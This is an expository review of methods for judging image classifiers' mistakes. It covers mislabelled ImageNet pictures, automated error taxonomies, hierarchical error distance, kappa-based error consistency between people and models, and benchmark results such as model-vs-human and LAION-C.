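A set of pictures chosen because models fail on them may include wrong labels as well as hard pictures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 supervised classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and checked the pictures that all of them missed against the new Prague labels. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11%, or 204 pictures, showed a single, correctly labelled object. ImageNet-M should have far fewer wrong labels, because the panel looked at every picture and every answer, and tried to list the correct labels that no model had yet given.

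The set is also tiny, so a score of 42 out of 68 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Vasudevan and colleagues advise against using it to rank models. In their example, a model that gets 40 right and makes only minor mistakes on the rest is better for some uses than one that gets 55 right but makes 13 major mistakes.

### An automatic sorter for 962 models

Expert panels are slow, and two panels may rate the same mistake differently. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced the panel with a program and used it to sort the mistakes of 962 models. The models covered most of the common designs, and their training sets ranged from ImageNet's million or so pictures to billions. For each answer that differs from the original label, the program makes six checks in a fixed order and stops at the first that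 applies.

1. The answer names a class that includes or duplicates the labelled one. "Tusker" passes for an African elephant.
2. The answer is another accepted label for the picture, such as "barn" where an ox stands in front of a barn.
3. The answer belongs to the same group as an accepted label. The team drew up 161 groups of classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as the cornet and the French horn. The program files these mistakes as fine-grained.
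4. The picture shows something similar to the answer that is not on ImageNet's list. To test this, the program finds the ten most similar training pictures and checks whether any has a label from the answer's group. If so, it uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a piece of text fits a picture, to compare related names on and off the list. An off-list name must win for the mistake to count as out-of-vocabulary.
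5. Vasudevan's panel listed the picture as non-prototypical.
6. The answer and an accepted label often occur together in other pictures. "Ski" for a person in a ski mask on a mountain is a spurious correlation by this test.

The first two checks remove answers that were correct, which make up a large part of the apparent errors. Peychev and colleagues call the errors left after all six checks *model failures* and treat them as the severe mistakes. The checks are ordered so that an error with several possible explanations gets the mildest one.

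Across the 962 models, those with higher top-1 accuracy made fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of those mistakes were model failures, the severe kind. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as steeply once top-1 accuracy passed roughly 80%. Among models with the same multi-label accuracy, those trained on larger datasets also tended to have a smaller share of failures.

This trend across 962 models is the best evidence that a classifier's accuracy helps predict how serious its mistakes are. Vasudevan's panel had found no clear sign that stronger models fix their major mistakes first, but it compared only two networks, whose top-1 accuracies were 1.4 points apart. If one ImageNet classifier scores 70% and another 90%, the second will probably make a smaller proportion of baffling mistakes.

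The trend does not show whether the mistakes counted as "severe" are ones a person would call severe. The program flagged 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes as model failures, while the panel rated about 155 as major. The program treats every fine-grained mistake as minor, but 36 of the 68 major mistakes in ImageNet-M are fine-grained. A model's score on this measure would therefore improve if it replaced its unexplained failures with obvious confusions between related classes.

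The program also identifies some kinds of mistake less reliably than others. Excluding the 62 failures, it agreed with the panel on the kind of mistake in 73% of cases. But it recognised only 7 of the 52 mistakes that the panel attributed to spurious correlation. I would put little weight on Peychev and colleagues' report that spurious correlations explain up to 15% of the best models' mistakes on man-made objects.

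Both the panel and the program sort mistakes when the right answer is already known. Catching the serious ones while a system is running is harder. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) divides mistakes into "human-like" and "non-human", and counts mistaking a cat for a dog as non-human. On one test set, 1,843 of a classifier's 4,280 mistakes were non-human. An automatic correction step without access to the labels removed only about 8% of them.

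### Distance in a class hierarchy

An older way to score a mistake's seriousness is to measure distance in a tree of classes, which needs no panel or set of checks. The distance is the height of the lowest branch that contains both the classifier's answer and the true class. The ImageNet contest had dropped this measure, but *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) revived it.

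In a small example tree, huskies and malamutes sit under "sled dog" (height 1), sled dogs and terriers under "dog" (height 2), dogs and cats under "mammal" (height 3), and mammals and ships under "thing" (height 4). Calling a husky a malamute scores 1, and calling a husky a container ship scores 4. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 pictures and makes ten mistakes, six of height 1, three of height 2 and one of height 4. The average height of its mistakes is (6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 1.6. A newer classifier makes only five mistakes, three of height 1, one of height 2 and one of height 4, but their average height is worse, at (3 + 2 + 4) / 5 = 1.8.

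The contest organisers averaged over all the pictures and gave correct answers a distance of zero. On that measure the first classifier scores 0.16 and the second 0.09, so the second looks much better. The two averages are related by

$$\text{average over all pictures} = \text{error rate} \times \text{average over mistakes}$$

When the average seriousness of a mistake varies little between classifiers, their ranking by hierarchical error depends mainly on how often they make mistakes. This explains why the organisers found that hierarchical error told them nothing beyond what top-5 error already had.

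Bertinetto and colleagues found that the error rate of well-known ImageNet networks had fallen sharply over the years, but the distribution of heights among the mistakes (how far up the class hierarchy the true and predicted labels first share a category) had hardly changed. They concluded that mistakes had become rarer but were "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic" when they occurred.

The two studies count different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the trend across 962 models. Bertinetto and colleagues used the original single labels, so a network that answers "barn" for the ox in front of the barn makes a mistake of great height. Peychev and colleagues removed such answers first, and found that they make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. Counting them as mistakes could have hidden a real improvement in the other errors. The later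 study also includes many stronger models, and for man-made objects the steepest decline came among the strongest.

Training can lower the height of a network's mistakes. One of the two methods that Bertinetto and colleagues propose splits the usual training penalty into steps down the tree, such as from "animal" to "dog" and from "dog" to "husky", and gives the upper steps more weight. On a 608-class subset of ImageNet with a tree 13 levels high, a strong version of this method reduced the average height of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.58. But it also raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.2%, so the average height over all pictures, counting correct answers as zero, rose from 2.20 to 2.45.

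The larger problem is that distance in the tree doesn't reflect how dangerous a mistake is. The death cap and Caesar's mushroom both belong to the genus *Amanita*, so a biological tree puts them one step apart, even though Caesar's mushroom is a delicacy and a death cap can kill. The distance is also the same in both directions, although mistaking the edible species for the deadly one only wastes a meal. Peychev's groups have the same weakness, since confusing two mushrooms would count as a minor mistake if an untrained person could confuse them too.

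Bertinetto and colleagues open by pointing out that, for a self-driving car, mistaking a person for a tree is far worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But WordNet groups people and trees as living things and puts lampposts among man-made objects, so a measure based on its hierarchy would rate the lamppost mistake as more serious.

A designer could draw a different tree, with edible mushrooms on one branch and poisonous ones on another. Bertinetto and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by shuffling the classes at random within the tree, and the networks became much worse at keeping their mistakes close to the correct class. Their explanation is that related classes usually look alike, and a network can use that similarity. It can use similarity much less when the tree separates lookalikes by whether they are poisonous, even though mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible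 one is the error a forager most needs it to avoid.

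## How to measure whether people and machines fail on the same images

Vasudevan's panel and Peychev's program both evaluated a classifier's mistakes without checking whether other people make them. A more direct test is to show the same images to people and the classifier and compare the results image by image. The usual measure is *error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for how much two raters agree.

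### Agreement beyond chance

Error consistency uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Over *N* images, their observed agreement is

$$p_{obs} = \frac{n_{\text{both right}} + n_{\text{both wrong}}}{N}$$

Two accurate observers will agree on most images however they work, simply because both are usually right. To allow for this, suppose that their mistakes fall independently. If the person's accuracy is *a* and the model's is *b*, they are both right on a share *ab* of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the agreement expected by chance is

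$$p_{exp} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 1 means the person and the machine fail on exactly the same images. A kappa of 0 means their mistakes overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative kappa means they overlap less.

Suppose a person misses 100 of 1,000 images and a model misses 50. Expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.860. If both miss the same 20 images, the person alone misses 80, the model alone misses 30, and both get the other 870 right. Observed agreement is 0.890, and kappa is 0.030 / 0.140, or about 0.21. The table shows how kappa changes with the number of shared misses.

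| Images both miss | Observed agreement | Kappa | Model's mistakes on images the person got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | −0.07 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.890 | 0.21 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.950 | 0.64 | 0 |

The last column counts unhuman mistakes in the first sense, meaning mistakes on images that people get right. With only one person, the count is rough because anyone misses a few easy images through inattention, so researchers test several people.

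Two people can also have a kappa as low as about 0.21. The two annotators in the 2014 ImageNet test both labelled 204 pictures, and their kappa on these was between 0.22 and 0.25, depending on which of them made more of the mistakes they did not share. The true value could be quite different because there were so few pictures, but the result is still a reason not to expect two people to score near 1.

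### Unequal accuracy and near-perfect accuracy

In the last row of the table, the person also got wrong every image the model got wrong, yet kappa is only 0.64 because the person failed on 50 more images that the model got right. Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement can be at most 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies, so the limit here is 0.95.

A bigger difference in accuracy greatly lowers the highest possible kappa. In one of their experiments, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the shape counted as the right answer. People averaged about 78% correct, and ResNet-50, a standard network, got 18%. For a person of average accuracy, kappa with that network could not have exceeded about 0.12, even if the person's and the network's mistakes had overlapped as much as possible.

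Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that differences in accuracy limit kappa more when comparing people with machines than when comparing people with each other. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their maximum possible kappa is higher. Accuracy alone can therefore explain some of the difference between human–human and human–machine kappas.

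Kappa is also of little use when observers make very few mistakes. If only one observer is perfect, kappa is 0 however many mistakes the other makes, because observed and expected agreement both equal the other's accuracy. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If both make only a few mistakes, a single image can change kappa greatly. For example, when two observers each miss 2 of 200 images, kappa is about −0.01 if they share no misses, 0.49 if they share one, and 1 if they share both.

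### Kappa as a copying probability

Klein and colleagues interpret kappa using a hypothetical model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and performs independently on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. For example, copying 30% of the results would produce a kappa of 0.3.

With unequal accuracies, there is an extra factor:

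$$\kappa = p_{copy} \cdot \frac{1 - a^2 - (1-a)^2}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy of the observer whose results the other copies. In the example with 20 shared misses, the factor is 0.18 / 0.14, or about 1.29, so the kappa of 0.21 corresponds to the model copying about 17% of the person's results. If the person copies the model instead, the same kappa corresponds to about 32%. Both percentages come from the same data, so neither establishes how the model works.

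The factor equals 1 whenever the observer being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images so that people classify half of them correctly. Kappa then has the same meaning for every model compared, regardless of its accuracy. Otherwise, a model that is more accurate than people can look less human-like simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

### How many images a comparison needs

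Researchers had usually published kappas without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculate them by *bootstrapping*. They draw *N* images at random from the *N* in the experiment, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

For the worked example, the interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.31. Two of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments used only 160 images. With that many images and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.45. Because that range includes zero, we couldn't tell whether the overlap was more than chance.

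The copying model lets experimenters estimate the width of the interval for kappa before they test anyone. In Klein and colleagues' simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images, and wider for observers with very high or very low accuracy. They advise at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They consider 50% accuracy ideal but settle on 75% because people lose motivation when a task is too hard.

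The advice rules out most ordinary photographs of everyday objects, because people get nearly all of them right. Experimenters usually blur, filter or otherwise distort pictures to lower accuracy, but a classifier may fail on distorted pictures for different reasons than on clear ones. The mistakes that first drew attention to the problem, such as mistaking a toothbrush for a bat, are on clear pictures. For clear pictures, the number of images that a model gets wrong and nearly everyone gets right is more informative than kappa.

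### Which earlier results survive

Klein and colleagues used their method to check the *model-vs-human* benchmark, which Robert Geirhos and others published in 2021. It compares 52 networks with people on pictures from 16 classes with 17 kinds of distortion, usually with four to six people for each kind. The benchmark calculates kappa separately for each level of distortion and averages the results, so Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation.

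People were still clearly more consistent with one another than any network was with people. The order of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. The team used Kendall's tau to compare the original ranking with the ranking from each of 10,000 bootstrap draws. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order (the paper gives 88%, which treats tau as the share itself). The benchmark can therefore separate strong networks from weak ones, but it cannot establish which of two closely ranked networks is more human-like.

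Brain-Score, a widely used ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, includes error consistency on the same pictures. A vision transformer trained with CLIP's method of matching pictures to text ranked first for consistency with people. The confidence intervals for the networks below it were so wide that any of the others in the top ten could have been second. These intervals are themselves uncertain, because Brain-Score had not kept the networks' answers to individual pictures, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them and assume an accuracy for each network.

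### Comparing the wrong answers

Kappa treats a shared failure the same way whether the two observers gave the same wrong answer or different ones. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two systems with nearly equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other for books. If both fail on the same bears, they have the same error consistency with any person.

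Their remedy is *misclassification agreement*, which applies kappa to the labels themselves, but only on images that both observers get wrong. Observed agreement is now the share of these images on which the two give the same wrong label. Expected agreement comes from how often each observer uses each label on them. If $q_i^A$ and $q_i^B$ are the shares of A's and B's wrong answers that name class *i*, then

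$$MA = \frac{q_{obs} - q_{exp}}{1 - q_{exp}}, \qquad q_{exp} = \sum_i q_i^A\, q_i^B$$

If the person and the model give the same wrong label on 12 of the 20 images they both misclassify, observed agreement is 0.6. If both spread their wrong answers evenly over the same four labels, expected agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. Misclassification agreement is then (0.6 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47.

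The experiment used 1,000 images, but this figure is calculated from only the 20 that both observers got wrong, so its margin of error is nearly 0.3 either way. A more accurate model would leave even fewer such images to compare. The measure is useless in a task with only two possible answers, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", because two observers who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

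Xu and colleagues also propose *class-level error divergence*, which does not need the two observers to have seen the same images. For each true class, it compares how their wrong answers are distributed over the other labels. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. In the version that Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use, the total is

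$$CLED = \sum_i w_i\, JSD(\pi_i^A, \pi_i^B)$$

where $\pi_i^A$ and $\pi_i^B$ are the two distributions of wrong answers for class *i*, and $w_i$ is that class's share of all the mistakes the two observers made. The 2024 version weights each class by its number of mistakes instead, so its totals grow with the number of mistakes and cannot be compared with the newer ones.

The measure needs only a confusion matrix, so it works on old experiments whose image-by-image records are lost. But like the matrix, it cannot show whether two observers fail on the same images.

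It can also make different observers look alike when they make few mistakes. The method adds half an imaginary answer to every label in each row to avoid empty distributions. Suppose one observer mistakes five bears for cats and another mistakes five for books. With 16 classes, the imaginary answers reduce the divergence for bears from 1 to about 0.27. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they reduce it to about 0.007, because 500 imaginary answers far outnumber the five real ones.

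### Confusions on individual images

An older experiment shows how much the measured agreement between people and machines depends on whether researchers compare classes or single images. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (2018), Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues made grey-scale pictures of 24 objects, such as a camel and a wrench, by placing each object at a random angle and size on an unrelated background. People saw each picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects had been in it. The team collected 927,296 answers from 1,472 people and trained five macaque monkeys to do the task for drops of juice.

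From these answers they built four patterns of increasing detail. The first has 24 values, one for how easily observers tell each object from all the others. The second has 276, one for each pair of objects. The third has 240, one for each picture, and the fourth has 5,520, one for each picture paired with each possible wrong answer. In the two picture-level patterns, they subtracted the average for the object, so that only differences between pictures of the same object remained.

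They then correlated each network's pattern with that of the pooled human answers. Random variation lowers a correlation even between identical observers, so they corrected for it:

$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\rho(m,h)}{\sqrt{\rho(m,m)\,\rho(h,h)}}$$

The corrected correlation is the raw correlation between model and people, divided by the square root of the product of two other correlations, one between two halves of the model's data and one between two halves of the human data. If the raw correlation is 0.48 and the two halves correlate at 0.9 for the model and 0.4 for people, the corrected value is 0.48 / √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.8. An exact replica of the human pool would be expected to score 1.

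The table gives the corrected values for the monkeys, a separate group of five people, and Inception-v3, the most human-like of the six networks tested.

| Pattern | Inception-v3 | Monkeys | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 objects | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 276 pairs of objects | 0.8 or more | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 240 pictures | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 5,520 picture–object pairs | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

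The network resembled people at least as closely as the monkeys did in which pairs of objects it confused. People, monkeys and networks all confused camels with dogs, for example. But its errors on individual pictures were much less like people's than the monkeys' errors were. Someone who looked only at the confusion matrix would have concluded that networks make human-like mistakes.

Rajalingham and colleagues tried several changes to Inception-v3, including sampling the input more like a retina does and training on millions of images generated the same way as the test images. None made it significantly more human-like on individual images. Differences in the objects' size, position, angle and contrast did not explain the gap between the model and people.

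The picture-level patterns come closest to measuring mistakes people would not make, in both senses, because they show which pictures are hard and which wrong answers are common. But they require a lot of data, on average about 1,400 human answers for each of the 240 pictures. They also pool many people's answers, which averages out individual quirks, so a single person would match the pattern less well than the group does.

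### What a value shows about strategy

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to test whether two observers use the same strategy to recognise objects. They treat similar mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always give the same output.

A high kappa can also come from the choice of images. Suppose that half the pictures in a 16-class test are perfectly clear and half are pure noise. Two observers who recognise every clear picture and guess at random on the rest will have a kappa of about 0.88, even though all they have in common is the ability to recognise clear pictures. Their misclassification agreement would be close to 0, since their guesses rarely match. Xu and colleagues (2024) found this combination of high kappa and low misclassification agreement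 mainly on heavily distorted pictures. The reverse was more common where accuracy was high, so they advise against relying on either measure alone.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a kappa of 0 means two observers are not using the same strategy. That holds only if their accuracies allow a higher value, there are enough images, and both observers respond reliably. A person who sees the same blurred photograph twice may answer differently the second time, so even one person's two attempts would not reach a kappa of 1.

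The average kappa between people on the same images is a better benchmark for a model than 1, which would mean perfect agreement. A model whose kappa with people is 0.2 is nearly as consistent with them as they are with one another if pairs of people average 0.25, but much less consistent if they average 0.6. Xu and colleagues (2026) divide each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same kind of distorted image. They leave out images so distorted that people can only guess, because agreement measures are uninformative when people and models both fail entirely.

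## What comparisons of human and machine mistakes have found

Geirhos and colleagues first applied error consistency in 2020 and found that neural networks misclassified much the same pictures as one another, but largely different ones from people. In their test, viewers see a picture for 200 milliseconds and then pick one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people had taken it in a laboratory on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that gave one object another object's texture. Sixteen networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The networks' labels covered breeds but not dogs in general, so the researchers averaged each network's confidence over all the breeds and compared that with the average for each other category.

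All sixteen were convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture. On the pictures with swapped textures, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080, so years of progress on ImageNet had brought no gain on this measure. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its makers modelled on the primate brain, scored only 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50.

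Unequal accuracy explains part of this gap. ResNet-50's low accuracy limited its agreement with people to about 0.12, and the measured 0.068 is more than half of that. The networks had similar accuracies, so their agreement with one another had no comparable limit. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison, because people got 75% right and the networks averaged 54%, which puts the limit near 0.56. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes but less human-like ones on ordinary photographs, though only two people had taken the photograph part of the test.

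### Fifty-two models and 17 kinds of altered picture

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) built the model-vs-human benchmark from a much larger set of human answers, 85,120 from 90 people. Twelve of its 17 kinds of picture were distorted, for example by noise, low contrast or rotation, usually in steps of increasing strength. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, pictures with swapped textures, and paintings of the original photograph. Each picture again appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short the brain's processing of it.

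The 52 models differed in design, training method and number of training pictures, which ranged from about a million to nearly a billion. More training pictures raised accuracy on the altered images more than any change of design did, and the best models beat people on most kinds of picture. More data did not always make the models' mistakes more like people's. Noisy Student, which trained on 300 million pictures, was much more accurate than people but made few of the same mistakes. The mistakes of CLIP, which trained on 400 million pictures with captions, were much closer to people's.

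The researchers tried to find out what made CLIP different. They used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this network was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50. Another ResNet-50, trained with CLIP's method of matching pictures to text, did very badly on altered images. They found that the method helped only when combined with the right network design.

Another group of networks was trained on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause errors. These networks relied more on shape, as people do, but were less accurate on pictures with ordinary distortions. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

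More accurate models made more human-like mistakes on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with swapped textures, where people were more accurate than most models. On sketches, CLIP and a network trained on 940 million pictures agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other twelve kinds of image, where the best models beat people, more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes.

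The limits on kappa could produce much of this split. For a person who gets 72% of pictures right, the highest possible kappa with a model is 0.74 if the model gets 60% right and 1 if it also gets 72%. The limit then falls to 0.62 for a model at 85% and 0.24 at 95%. Gains in accuracy therefore raise this limit until the model reaches the human level and lower it afterwards, so the same improvement in recognition can raise kappa on sketches and lower it on low-contrast photographs.

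### Image generators and blurred pictures

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) gave the same test to three programs that generate pictures from text. One of them, Google's Imagen, classifies a picture by adding random noise to it and then trying to remove the noise 16 times, each time with a prompt that names a different category, such as "A bad photo of a dog". Its answer is the category whose reconstruction comes closest to the original.

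Imagen's kappa with people was 0.31, the highest anyone had reported on this benchmark. When an image's shape and texture indicated different objects, Imagen chose the one matching the shape in 99% of the cases in which it chose either, compared with 96% for people. Jaini and colleagues suggested that training a model to remove noise might make it focus on an object's overall form. When they trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise, its kappa rose only from 0.21 to 0.24.

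Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen had received every picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, while most of the other models received pictures of 224 by 224. So they shrank or blurred the pictures for OpenCLIP, an openly available model trained with CLIP's method, without retraining it. The table gives averages over the 17 kinds of picture from both papers.

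| System | Accuracy (%) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 trained with noise | 57 | 0.24 |
| ViT-L (14 million training pictures) | 73 | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B (4 billion training pictures) | 80 | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 71 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 72 | 0.37 |
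| OpenCLIP, with a learned filter | 73 | 0.38 |

Blurring raised OpenCLIP's kappa by 0.09 but lowered its accuracy by six points. Shrinking the pictures produced most of the same gain in kappa and lowered accuracy by three points. Klein and colleagues found wide intervals on this benchmark, so the order of the last three rows means little. The learned filter's 0.38 is also inflated, because the researchers fitted its 12,544 values to the same set of fewer than 12,000 pictures that they tested it on.

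The blurred model's accuracy equals the human average, which leaves the most room for agreement, but this cannot fully explain why its mistakes resemble people's. ViT-L and Imagen are also within a point of human accuracy, and their kappas are 0.21 and 0.31. Removing fine detail itself seems likely to have made OpenCLIP's mistakes more like people's, although an overall average can hide differences on particular distortions.

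Wolff and colleagues also have good evidence about why. The human eye blurs what it sees, and the early stages of vision lose more fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. They built a filter from 1979 measurements of how well people see contrast at different levels of detail, adjusted for a 200-millisecond view. They did not fit the filter to the benchmark, but it still gave a kappa of 0.365. The ordinary OpenCLIP had received a sharper picture than the people it was compared with could see.

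A blurred model's mistakes therefore resemble those of someone who has looked for a fifth of a second. The researchers did not test longer viewing because people with more time make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are due more to lapses of attention. A doctor can study a scan for several minutes, so a model that makes the mistakes people make at a glance may be no easier for the doctor to predict than a less blurred one.

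### Six distortions that the web does not contain

Models that learn from billions of web pictures have already seen plenty of blur and noise, so doing well on blurred test pictures may just reflect familiarity. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur online:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of about the right colour.
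- Vertical lines redraws it with short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers much of the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches cut from other photographs.

Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the test again uses 16 categories, though some differ from the earlier list. Nineteen students classified 600 pictures each, giving 11,400 answers. They had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, more than ten times as long as in the earlier experiments, and earned a bonus for high scores. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people classified pictures with any given distortion.

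Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage that people and three of the models got right, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is related to EVA-02 but larger.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
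| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

The models' overall lead comes mostly from the last three distortions. On mosaics, the best person beat every model in the study's full results, and people also did better than all the models on the strongest vertical lines. At full strength, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models succeed there by using whatever background remains visible.

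The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far the models' mistakes overlapped with people's. The kappas range from 0 to 0.4 in the main text but from 0.15 to 0.45 in the appendix caption. Li and colleagues conclude from these figures that recent models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

These kappas are hard to interpret because only one person saw each picture, so there is no measure of agreement between people to compare them with. On the older benchmark, the average kappa between two people was 0.43.

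Differences in accuracy add to the problem. The best model got 98.6% of the checkerboard pictures right, against 53.1% for the average person, so its kappa on them could not have exceeded about 0.03. Mixing easy pictures with nearly hopeless ones raises kappa, however, and the human answers seem to have been pooled across all five strengths. LAION-C is good evidence that the best models now recognise many distorted objects that people cannot, which lowers kappa without showing that the models make mistakes people would not.

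### Mild and severe distortion

Adding up results over distortions also hides the fact that "strength 3" can be trivial for one distortion and impossible for another. Xu and colleagues (2026) put the 2021 benchmark's distortions on a common scale by measuring how much each one lowers human accuracy. They first convert each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The score for a distortion is then

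$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are the average logits on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. Suppose that people get 95% of clear pictures right and 75% of distorted ones. The logits are 2.94 and 1.10, and with a standard deviation of 0.6 the score is about −3.1. A blur and a change of contrast with the same score are equally hard for people, however different they look.

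The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance.

In the near group, two people tended to fail on the same pictures, often with the same wrong answer. Mild distortion seems to mislead several viewers in the same way. In the far group, the pictures people failed on overlapped less, and their wrong answers varied even more. At very low contrast, however, people still failed on the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

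Under mild distortion, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did. (The paper's introduction reverses this finding, but its results and abstract support the order given here.) Under severe distortion, vision transformers were closer to people, and the convolutional networks' kappas with people fell almost to zero on blurred and noisy pictures. Models trained on pictures and text did well at both levels of distortion. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

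Vision transformers were often the most accurate models on clear pictures but the least human-like under mild distortion. This fits the idea that greater accuracy makes mistakes less human. But the scale matches distortions by how hard they are for people, so two models can still differ greatly in accuracy on the same distortions. Xu and colleagues divide by the agreement between people, which allows for inconsistent human answers but doesn't correct for differences in accuracy between models and people. The convolutional networks' sharp drop in similarity to people under severe distortion may partly reflect their low accuracy there.

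### Silhouettes and newer models

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 of the earlier silhouettes. The human answers came from the same ten people as in the 2020 comparison. The networks tested in 2020 were about 20 percentage points less accurate than these people, but 34 of the 45 models in the new study were more accurate.

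Four of the 34 also matched the consistency between people, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The other 30 fell short, though half reached at least 78% of the human level. Each model's result is uncertain because the test used only 80 pictures. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human value, so its true consistency may be slightly above or below the human level.

Across the 45 models, accuracy and consistency with people had a rank correlation of 0.38. More accurate models therefore tended to be somewhat more human-like, although the paper's title suggests a trade-off. The relationship is loose, with large exceptions. CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly as consistent with them as they were with one another, while SigLIP was more accurate but shared few of their mistakes.

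Kappa is free to vary when accuracy is fixed, as Athreya and Malladi argue, but only within limits. People classify about 75% of these silhouettes correctly, so a model that classified 95% correctly could not have a kappa above about 0.27 with a typical person.

Their other three tasks were to pick the odd one out of three coloured marks, to pick the odd one out of three objects, and to say how many colours a chart contained. Models that did well on one task often did poorly on another, with rank correlations between tasks from 0.15 to 0.62. So a network that learns to group objects as people do will not necessarily fail on the same silhouettes as people. Lukas Muttenthaler and others have tried to make networks more human in this way, by training them on people's judgements of which objects are alike.

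### Does greater accuracy make mistakes less human?

Li and colleagues describe better performance as now indicating "super-human (in other words, less human-like) vision models". Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine more accurate than people must use features that people do not, and that this should generally make its behaviour less like theirs. Both papers rely on kappa, which can fall even as a model stops making mistakes that people would not make.

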